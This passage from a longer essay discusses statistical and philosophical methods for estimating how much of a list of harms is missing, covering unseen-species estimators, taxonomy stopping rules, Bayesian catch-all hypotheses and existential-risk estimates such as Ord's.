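There is no general upper bound to go with the lower one. For example, there could be a million further categories, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing any given accident. Together they would cause one accident in a million, so only about one in 5,000 samples of 200 accidents would include any of them. The inspector's figures would almost certainly look the same whether the true total was 16 or 1,000,016. Mao and Lindsay quote Good's remark that there may nearly always be "a very large number of extremely rare species". They also prove that a method for setting an upper limit on the odds that a category goes undetected can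 deliver true 95% confidence only if the limit it gives is infinite at least 95% of the time.

### New cases and second lists

The inspector could instead keep his 12 categories fixed and sort 200 new accidents. If the true proportion of misfits is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So if he finds no misfits, he can say with 95% confidence that they make up fewer than about 1.5% of accidents. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

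This result would also suggest that his earlier estimate was too high, because a missing mass of 2% would produce no misfits in 200 cases less than 2% of the time. He can't apply the rule to the original 200 accidents, because he drew up the categories to fit them. He would also need three million accidents without a misfit to bring the limit down to one in a million.

Another method, capture-recapture, needs two lists. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that the 12 categories came from two inspectors, one of whom found nine and the other eight, with five in common. The second found five of the first one's nine, so he seems to catch about five-ninths of whatever there is. If his eight are five-ninths of the total, the total is

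9 × 8/5 = 14.4,

and the two of them have missed two or three.

The estimate is more worrying for the clinic workshops that listed 61 and 72 hazards. Their lists had at most 30 hazards in common, and even an overlap of 30 gives an estimated total of 146, of which the workshops together found 103.

The calculation assumes that finding a hazard in one search doesn't make the other search more likely to find it. But two teams with the same training tend to notice and miss the same things, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Neither team has any chance of listing a mechanism that depends on unknown physics, so such a mechanism doesn't affect the overlap and the estimate misses it entirely.

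### How far ahead one can see

Good and Toulmin's formula also works for periods of other lengths. If Φ₁ categories have appeared once, Φ₂ twice and so on, then the expected number of new ones in a further sample t times as large is about

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For the inspector's next 20 accidents, t is 0.1 and the estimate is about 0.4 − 0.02, or 0.38 new categories. For his next 200, t is 1, and each category on his list adds 1 to the estimate if it contains an odd number of accidents and subtracts 1 if it contains an even number. Depending on the exact counts for the six common categories, the estimate could be −4, 0, 4 or 8. The formula was much better suited to Corbet's hundreds of species. It breaks down when t is above 1, because a category with 70 accidents contributes a term of t⁷⁰, more than 10²¹ when t is 2.

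Orlitsky and colleagues tamed these terms by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cuts, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They then proved how far any method can go. They measure error as the average value of

((predicted number − actual number)/nt)²

for whichever distribution makes it largest, where n is the number of cases so far. For their own estimators, this error is at most a·n^(−1/t) for every n and every t of at least 1. For *any* estimator, once t is above some fixed constant, it is at least b·n^(−c/t). Here a, b and c are constants that do not depend on n, t or the distribution. It follows that the largest t one can reach at a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

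How far ahead we can predict, as a multiple of the number of cases already recorded, grows only with the logarithm of that number. If we ignore the constants, the best estimator in "Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species" needs about 1,500 recorded cases to predict how many new categories will appear in the next 3,000, with a typical error of 300 categories, or 10% of the number of new cases. Predicting for ten times as many new cases as recorded ones, instead of twice as many, takes about a trillion recorded cases for the same percentage error.

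Even the theorem's positive result is of little use for short lists. The quantity nt is the largest number of new categories that could appear, one for each new case. With 400 new accidents, an error of 10% of nt is 40 categories, which is too large to be useful for a list of 12. The limit applies to the worst possible distribution, so someone who knew that there were few kinds of accident could do better, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the sample.

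Eriksson goes further ahead by following earlier statisticians in assuming a power-law tail, which means roughly that rarer and rarer categories keep appearing in a regular pattern. He estimates the exponent α as the proportion of known categories seen only once, here 4/12 or one third. If S is the number of categories seen so far, the predicted number of new ones is

S × ((1 + t)^α − 1).

The inspector should find 12 new categories in the next 1,400 accidents and 108 in the next 199,800. But a power law of this kind has infinitely many categories, so assuming one means assuming that the list will never be complete.

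### When the distribution changes

All of these methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. If the inspector's accidents had all happened between 1890 and 1894, his 2% might have been an excellent forecast for early 1895. But hardly anyone had yet been exposed to X-rays, so calculations from the old records could not have given any indication of the burns of 1896.

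Discoveries may also come in groups. Eriksson imagines that all the animals in a region live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none. Predictions can then be arbitrarily bad, depending on how many species the cave holds and how hard the cave is to find. To prove his results for species that are found in groups, he has to limit the size of the groups. The history of X-ray burns, radium poisoning and the atomic bomb is somewhat similar to the cave example, since one period of discovery led to all three.

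Even if the distribution never changed, the missing mass would measure only how often unlisted harms occur, not how much damage they do. A category that causes one accident in ten million has about one chance in 50,000 of appearing among 200 records. If one such accident killed all eight billion people on Earth, the category would account for an average of 800 deaths per accident across all accidents, far more than the 12 recorded categories combined. A larger sample wouldn't reveal this category, because nobody would be alive to record it.

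### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Most people who build taxonomies don't make any of these estimates, and stop when new material no longer changes the result. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, turned this habit into a set of rules. Researchers alternate between sorting cases and reasoning from theory, and check after each round whether the taxonomy meets the "ending conditions" they have chosen. One of these is that the last round added no new dimensions or characteristics. (A dimension is something one sorts by, such as root cause, and its characteristics are the possible answers.)

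Suppose the inspector reads reports in batches of 20 and stops when a batch adds no new category. If the missing mass is 2%, a batch contains nothing new with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so he would probably stop after the next batch with categories still missing. If that batch does add a category, he continues until one doesn't, which will eventually happen.

Nickerson and colleagues want taxonomies that are useful rather than "correct", and they do not claim that their rule proves completeness. They call a taxonomy "comprehensive" if it can classify all *known* objects in its domain, and they require that people can extend it when new types appear. A taxonomy that satisfies their rule is therefore, at best, exhaustive for the objects recorded so far.

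Another of their conditions, that every characteristic must have at least one example, is a poor fit for dangers. Researchers who find a characteristic without an example must find one or delete the characteristic. A compiler who followed this rule in 1914 would have had to delete H. G. Wells's fictional atomic bomb. Researchers can choose which conditions to apply, and those listing possible catastrophes should omit this one.

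*A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2026) shows what the method can achieve. It classifies the failures of programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and control large sums of money. Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro took 23 kinds of failure from the literature and revised the classification in five rounds. In the fifth, they replaced three dimensions with a new one that ranks each failure's impacts, yet they report that no new dimensions or characteristics emerged in that round. On a strict reading, the method required a sixth round. But the change affected how they describe failures, not which failures they list, so it gives little reason to suspect that a kind of failure is missing.

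They then tested the finished taxonomy, as Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) recommend in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*. They searched the literature more systematically, matched the effects of each of the 94 vulnerabilities in an existing catalogue to a kind of failure, and classified incidents reported after the first search ended. They found no new kind of failure.

This is much better evidence than a fifth round that found nothing new, because the later incidents played no part in building the taxonomy. The catalogue is weaker evidence, since it too consists of what people had already noticed. Even if its 94 entries had been a random sample, up to about 3% of vulnerabilities could still cause an unlisted failure, by the rule of three. Vidal and colleagues can fairly claim to cover the failures reported so far and most of those likely in the near future, but not those that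 would arise if Ethereum's developers let contracts do something new.

Zhang (2026) claims more for the ending conditions in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which sorts people who might misuse AI models by six attributes, including money, technical skill and time. Zhang goes through all 13 of Nickerson's conditions, reports that a final review led to no changes, and says the objective conditions "ensure" that the characteristics are collectively exhaustive. The five bands for money are exhaustive, but only because they run from below $1,000 to above $10 million, so every sum falls into one. That doesn't show that there is no seventh attribute, such as a willingness to die.

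*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) describes a different test. Each of its 66 types of harm was kept only if removing it would leave some harms impossible to express. This can show that every category is necessary, but the taxonomy could still lack categories for other harms. The researchers also tried the taxonomy on futuristic harms from 16 works of science fiction, which go beyond recorded cases but include only harms that a writer had already imagined.

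### The no-alternatives argument

Someone who has searched hard for a missing mechanism and found nothing may feel that the failure is evidence that none exists. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, at least in science, failing to find an alternative to a theory can be evidence for it. They focus on theories that current experiments can't test, such as string theory. They point out that particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism long before detecting the Higgs particle, because nobody had found another explanation that fitted the data.

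The proof rests on five conditions, where a theory counts as right if it agrees with all past and future observations.

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is right.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
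4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives we consider possible such that the larger makes both a failed search and the theory's being right strictly less likely.

If these assumptions hold, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is right. This is true even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

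Dawid and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. A failed search for alternatives also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for the people searching, and it may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. How much the theory gains depends on the prior probabilities. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), Tushar Menon argued that the gain is significant only if one chooses these implausibly. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the necessary values are plausible in a successful research field.

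For a taxonomy, the theory is that the list is complete, and the alternatives are the mechanisms missing from it. Suppose we begin with a 50% chance that the list is complete, and a search for missing mechanisms finds none. If the list is incomplete, a capable team has a 20% chance of getting this result, while a team without the necessary concepts is certain to get it.

| Chance beforehand that the team lacks the concepts | Chance afterwards that it lacks them | Chance afterwards that the list is complete |
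|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 78% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 94% | 52% |

Engineers looking for dangerous combinations of familiar processes are probably near the top row, because they already understand the parts. People looking for mechanisms that depend on undiscovered physics are near the bottom row or below it. A panel of doctors in 1894 would have found no mechanisms like X-ray burns, whether one existed or ten. The argument fails in such cases because the fifth condition is not met.

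Searching with instruments is different because it can reveal a force that nobody has thought of. The experiment with the platinum discs would have revealed any strong enough fifth force. When experimenters find nothing, they have good evidence against every force their apparatus could have detected.

The second condition is also doubtful for harms. The subjects with the most undiscovered mechanisms are probably the ones people understand least, where searching is hardest. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem. But if searching tends to be harder where more mechanisms are missing, a failed search is weaker evidence of completeness than the table suggests.

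Dawid and colleagues suggest choosing a starting probability by looking at how similar theories have fared. For a taxonomy, this means looking at earlier lists. Physicists' discoveries since 1938 have added no new primitive to lists of harms, so one can start with a fairly high probability that the list of primitives is complete for ordinary conditions. Merely thinking hard about unknown physics will hardly raise that probability. A failed search for new combinations would be much more informative. The starting probability that the list of combinations is complete should be low, however, because accidents and audits keep revealing combinations that nobody had listed.

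## Giving a probability to the unlisted, and planning for it

The no-alternatives argument starts from a probability that the list is complete. Anyone who assigns that probability also assigns one to something being missing from the list, and philosophers disagree about whether people can do this sensibly. Planners do it anyway, at least implicitly, because if they budget nothing for unlisted dangers, they are treating them as negligible.

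### Why Bayesian reasoning needs a full list

Suppose a doctor in 1896 wants to explain the burns of people who work with X-ray tubes. He considers two causes, ozone from the apparatus and electric discharge. Bayes's theorem gives the probability he should assign to a hypothesis H after seeing some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(E | H), called the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. To calculate P(E), the doctor has to add up P(H) × P(E | H) for every hypothesis that might be true, so the total will be wrong if his list leaves one out.

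If an investigator of X-ray burns divides all the probability between ozone and electrical discharge, he gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the rays themselves burn skin. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no experiment could lead him to the right answer.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the seriously proposed hypotheses is true. This is the Bayesian form of a residual category. For illustration, the doctor might assign probabilities of 0.5 to ozone, 0.3 to discharge and 0.2 to the catch-all.

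The difficulty comes with the next piece of evidence. Say the apparatus burns a man through a thick coat. The doctor would have given this a 1% chance if ozone were responsible and a 2% chance if discharge were, but he has no idea how likely it is if the cause is something nobody has thought of. If we call that likelihood x, the new probability of the catch-all is

0.2x / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2x).

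The probability of the catch-all falls to about 2% if x is 0.1% and rises to 95% if x is 100%. The probability of ozone also depends on x, and can be anywhere from 2% to 45%. Only the relative odds of the named causes, now 5 to 6 for ozone against discharge, don't depend on x.

### Shaving a hypothesis off the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, base a version of Bayesian reasoning on the comparisons that remain. They agree with Shimony that giving the catch-all a definite value isn't sensible, so they would replace the doctor's 0.2 with a symbol. The method is easier to follow with the number left in.

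When the doctor thinks of the rays, he goes back to the probabilities he had before the coat and takes 0.05 from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off".

| | Ozone | Discharge | Rays | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before he thinks of the rays | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| After | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Shares of the named causes only, before | 62.5% | 37.5% | – | – |
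| Shares of the named causes only, after | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% | – |

Ozone and discharge keep their ratio of 5 to 3 throughout. The doctor can then use the coat again. If he would have given the rays an 80% probability of burning through it, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.005 for ozone, 0.006 for discharge and 0.04 for the rays. The rays began a tenth as likely as ozone and are now eight times as likely as it.

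In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant kitchen, and all five test positive for *Salmonella*. She had assumed that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. If she thought the two equally likely before testing, the results make a careless kitchen over three million times as likely as a clean one. But even a careless kitchen had only about a 0.03% chance of infecting all five dishes. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

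A reasoner who considers only the first two hypotheses would be almost certain of the wrong answer. The warning sign is that every named hypothesis made the evidence very improbable, and anyone investigating an injury that fits no category well can look for the same sign.

Earman worried that the catch-all's probability would run low. If each new hypothesis takes a quarter of what remains of the doctor's 0.2, the tenth starts with less than 0.4%. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing the catch-all's value, so for most purposes their reasoner uses only probabilities that assume the truth is among the named hypotheses. She can say that ozone is likelier than discharge, but not how likely either is outright. They openly accept this limitation, but it is a serious one for somebody compiling a taxonomy, because the value they leave unspecified is the probability that something is missing.

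### A lost guarantee

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, with any probability above zero, their predictions will almost certainly come to match the true probabilities as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that people who follow Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme can lose this guarantee.

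They keep it if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. But nobody can tell when the true one has arrived, so people may go on proposing false ones for ever. Imagine a machine that prints 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, and a reasoner who already has the right hypothesis about it. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis on which the next digit is certain to be 0, and she gives it 20%. Even if all her remaining probability is on the truth, she now expects a 0 with probability

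0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28%,

when the right figure is 10%. If such proposals never stop, her predictions never settle.

Giving new hypotheses a small prior doesn't solve the problem, because someone who invents a hypothesis after seeing the data can make it fit perfectly. Suppose the machine has printed nine 1s and one 0. The true hypothesis gave that exact sequence a probability of about 4%, while a hypothesis tailored to it gives 100%. A prior of 1 in 200 is then enough to raise the tailored hypothesis's posterior probability above 10%. With a longer sequence, an even smaller prior would be enough.

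Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a repair that gives a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. They treat the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did, and they limit its prior. The hypothesis can then gain probability only by predicting what happens next. Auditors who freeze a taxonomy before testing it follow the same rule.

The repair gives up the attraction of the original scheme, which was that old evidence could support a newly proposed hypothesis. The five positive dishes would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips, so the inspector would have to try a strip on something she knew to be clean. Losing the old evidence matters little when another test costs a few pence, but it matters a lot when that evidence is a disaster that nobody can or should repeat. The guarantee also begins only after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis,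 so it doesn't cover a mechanism that nobody thinks of.

### Whether a new idea should disturb old comparisons

Coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before is known as awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that it should leave existing comparisons alone. If P gives a person's probabilities beforehand and P⁺ gives them afterwards, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that she already took seriously,

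P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

This rule is called reverse Bayesianism, and the doctor followed it when he kept ozone and discharge at 5 to 3.

Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples in *Beyond Uncertainty*. In one, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You have seen nothing new, but an affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends.

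The idea of nuclear winter had a similar effect on estimates of the harm from nuclear war. In 1980 someone could have compared the chance that most deaths would be in the countries attacked with the chance that most would be elsewhere. The idea that smoke might ruin harvests far from any explosion raised the second chance relative to the first.

A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learn something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps to justify the second. They seem right that the division is artificial, though both sides allow you to end up with the same probabilities. The rule is safe when the new possibility has no bearing on the old comparison, but they doubt that any rule of this kind holds in general. Someone who adds a cell to a taxonomy may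 therefore have to re-estimate the risks in the old cells.

### Expecting surprises

Steele and Stefánsson also object to the catch-all itself. To understand "all the other ways the world might be", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which she lacks. And many people never suspect that they have left anything out, so a model that includes a catch-all misdescribes their reasoning.

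They accept a more modest version for people who do suspect a gap. This "subjective catch-all" stands for whatever the person thinks she may have missed. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its advocates admit they don't know most of the side effects.

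Suppose that a policymaker thinks geoengineering would be 10 units better than doing without it under every outcome she can describe, and gives a 10% chance to outcomes she can't describe. If she maximises expected value and still refuses, she must think that it would be more than 90 units *worse* on average in the undescribed cases, since

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0.

Caution about the unknown is therefore compatible with ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. She might defend her pessimism by pointing out that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been harmful. However, the 90 units are a difference between two options, and further warming might also have unforeseen harmful effects. A policymaker's comparison is incomplete unless it counts the unknowns of not acting as well as those of acting.

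Steele and Stefánsson also discuss a consistency requirement for people who expect to learn of new possibilities. Their present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. For example, someone can reasonably give the unlisted 20% today if she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 35% or at 5%. If she expects to end up higher on average, she should already have raised her estimate. Similarly, someone who believes that experts tend to start with high estimates for new dangers and lower them with study should lower the estimate now.

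### The orthodox catch-all

De Canson (2024) disagrees with most of this literature, and argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that an ordinary catch-all can be given an ordinary probability. In one example, someone holding a wrapped book thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If she gives a probability to "a novel or poems", probability theory requires her to give one to "neither" as well, whether or not she expects to learn of new genres. When she hears of short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". The range of possibilities stays the same, but she now draws a finer distinction within it.

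The usual objection is that nobody can have evidence about a hypothesis without knowing its content. De Canson answers that people often do. Someone who is given a book by a person they know loves experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Likewise, a physicist impressed by how many past theories failed can be confident that the true theory is not yet on the list. Named hypotheses can be harder to judge than the catch-all. If someone with no training in physics hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, they have no idea which is likelier.

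This is a convincing defence of giving the catch-all *some* probability. There is evidence about unlisted harms as a group. For example, *Homo sapiens* has survived for a long time, and no new primitives have appeared in lists of harms since 1938.

The likelihoods are harder to estimate. A person who knows what experimental books tend to be like can guess how heavy the parcel should be. But nobody has a sample of undiscovered lethal mechanisms to show whether to expect burns, infertility or the sudden destruction of everything. A planner may therefore be able to defend a rough probability for unlisted mechanisms today without knowing how next year's evidence should change it.

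In practice, the two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Steele and Stefánsson would also let a planner who suspects a gap in the list give it a probability. But they reject the claim that every reasoner has such a probability, even those who have never considered that their list might be incomplete.

### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist George Shackle thought probability was the wrong tool for this job. In *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961), he objected that because probabilities must add up to one, a person who thinks of another hypothesis has to take probability from something else on her list, even if she has learned nothing against it. He called the last item on such lists the residual hypothesis, and he wanted a measure that would not require dividing a fixed total between it and the others.

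His alternative was to ask how surprised a person would be if something turned out to be true. Potential surprise is zero for anything that seems perfectly possible and highest for anything that seems impossible. On a scale of 0 to 10, the doctor might give ozone 0, discharge 2 and the residual hypothesis 0. When he thinks of the rays, he can give them 0 as well without changing the other numbers. The surprise attached to "ozone or discharge" is the smaller of the two values, here 0, so the values don't have to add up to a fixed total.

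This is a good way to say that something is possible for all anyone knows, without implying that it is likely. It can also reflect evidence. Someone who accepts Carroll's argument about everyday physics would be very surprised by a new force at work in a hospital, but hardly surprised by one at energies no experiment has reached.

Potential surprise is much less helpful for deciding how much to spend. A planner can't multiply it by a number of deaths to get an expected loss, or use it to rank a hundred dangers that all score zero. Shackle suggested that people facing a choice concentrate on the bad outcome they notice most because it is both serious and unsurprising. If the residual hypothesis scores zero and includes the end of the world, it could dominate every decision, including the decision to do nothing.

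### What experts have estimated

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance that an "unforeseen" anthropogenic risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He estimates other anthropogenic risks separately, at 1 in 50. In *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong give "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing what they call an infinite impact over a similar period. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is about 33 times as large.

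Both estimates are judgements. Ord did not calculate his from a model, and he warns that his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. Applied to 1 in 30, that gives a range of about 1% to 10%, which still excludes the 0.1% estimate.

Comparing some of their other estimates helps to explain the gap.

| Risk over about a century | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord's figure is larger by |
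|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 20 times |
| Engineered disease | 1 in 30 | 0.01% | 330 times |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 1 in 30 | 0.1% | 33 times |

Ord is also far more pessimistic about named dangers, so the thirtyfold difference doesn't show a special disagreement about unnamed ones. Pamlin and Armstrong take the unknown more seriously than Ord does, relative to the other dangers on their list. They think it is ten times as dangerous as engineered disease, while Ord rates the two equally.

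The definitions also differ. Ord counts anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Pamlin and Armstrong count extinction, or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers. Their row for the unknown includes risks, some already named, that look extremely unlikely individually but might add up.

A third figure comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. Subtracting their median estimates for AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural diseases, and other natural causes leaves about 0.5% for superforecasters and 1.4% for experts. These remainders may partly result from subtracting medians, which don't add up the way one person's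 probabilities should. Some of the remaining probability also belongs to familiar dangers that had no question of their own.

It is hard to tell whether such estimates are too high or too low. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people assign too little probability to unlisted causes. But someone who wants to seem humble can write 3% as easily as 0.1%, and there is no record of past human extinctions to check either figure against. Anyone who gives an extremely small estimate would have to answer the objection that the argument behind it might be mistaken.

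None of these estimates isolates new physics. Ord's 1 in 30 would cover an unforeseen weapon built on known chemistry, a social collapse that nobody predicted, or a process unknown to science, and he doesn't divide it among them. If new physics accounted for a tenth of the total, its probability would be 1 in 300. If it accounted for a hundredth, its probability would be 1 in 3,000. The historical cases suggest that most of the total should go to new combinations, but there are too few cases to determine the share.

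### Protecting what people depend on

A planner can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting from what a disaster would damage. Shahar Avin and colleagues, in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), sort scenarios by which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people might not prevent or contain it. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) that researchers concentrate too much on spectacular hazards and too little on vulnerabilities (the weaknesses that would let a hazard do great damage) and exposure (how much of humanity lies in its path).

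These lists, like other lists of effects, can cover a mechanism that nobody has described. For example, someone who stored a year's food in 1975 in case a volcano darkened the sky would also have had some protection against nuclear winter, which nobody calculated until 1982.

The ozone layer shows how this can work for detection. By 1930 scientists knew that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, so they could have listed it among the things people depend on without knowing that a refrigerant might destroy it. The British researchers who reported the Antarctic loss in 1985 found it in measurements that had begun for other reasons in the 1950s, long before Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs.

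Such lists have gaps too. People may depend on something without knowing it, and a general safeguard may fail against a particular cause. For example, stored food does not protect people from a disease that spreads among those who share it.

### Defence in depth

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then

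P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global).

If the three factors have invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, they multiply to a risk of 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk. A planner who can't prevent an unlisted danger can therefore reduce the risk as much by improving the odds at a later stage.

Prevention is usually the weakest layer against unlisted harms, because governments can't ban a process they have never heard of. They can still demand more caution for experiments that would create conditions nature has never produced, even without a theory of what might go wrong. Resilience is the most general layer, because supplies and skills spread across many isolated places would help a few people survive a wide range of disasters.

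The multiplication is correct for any danger, but the values can be very different for one nobody has studied. An unlisted mechanism might defeat response and resilience together, just as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled all five cooling systems. For vacuum decay, the second and third factors are both effectively 100%, so only prevention could help. Layers protect well against disasters that spread slowly or leave some places untouched, but nobody knows what share of unlisted disasters are like that.

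### Whether a higher estimate should change priorities

Dickens acknowledges that a higher estimate for unknown risks might not change priorities much. The size of a risk matters less to a planner than how much of it the next million pounds would remove. Ord gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks the same probability, 1 in 30. Suppose one programme could remove 1% of the pandemic risk and another, for the same money, could remove 0.1% of the unforeseen risk. The pandemic programme would do ten times as much good. The unforeseen risk would have to be about 1 in 3 for the two programmes to do equal good.

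A higher estimate also only slightly reduces the value of work on named dangers over the coming century. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if something unforeseen destroys civilisation anyway. Replacing Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% with Ord's 1 in 30 lowers the chance of escaping the unlisted dangers from 99.9% to 96.7%. If the dangers are independent, this reduces the value of preventing each named catastrophe by the same proportion, about 3%, so their ranking stays the same.

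The estimate matters much more to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If the same risk returned every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 centuries at a risk of 1 in 1,000, but only about 30 at 1 in 30. That would make a lasting reduction in the unlisted risk far more valuable than a temporary one. But the calculation holds only if the danger is independent from one century to the next, which is wrong for a process that the laws of nature either permit or rule out.

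A higher estimate of the probability of unlisted dangers would probably affect which safeguards a planner chooses. Asteroid deflection helps only with asteroids, whereas a way to grow food without sunlight would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or some unlisted event that darkened the sky. A planner who finds the two about equally worthwhile for the known dangers should choose the food, and the case for it grows stronger as her estimate rises.
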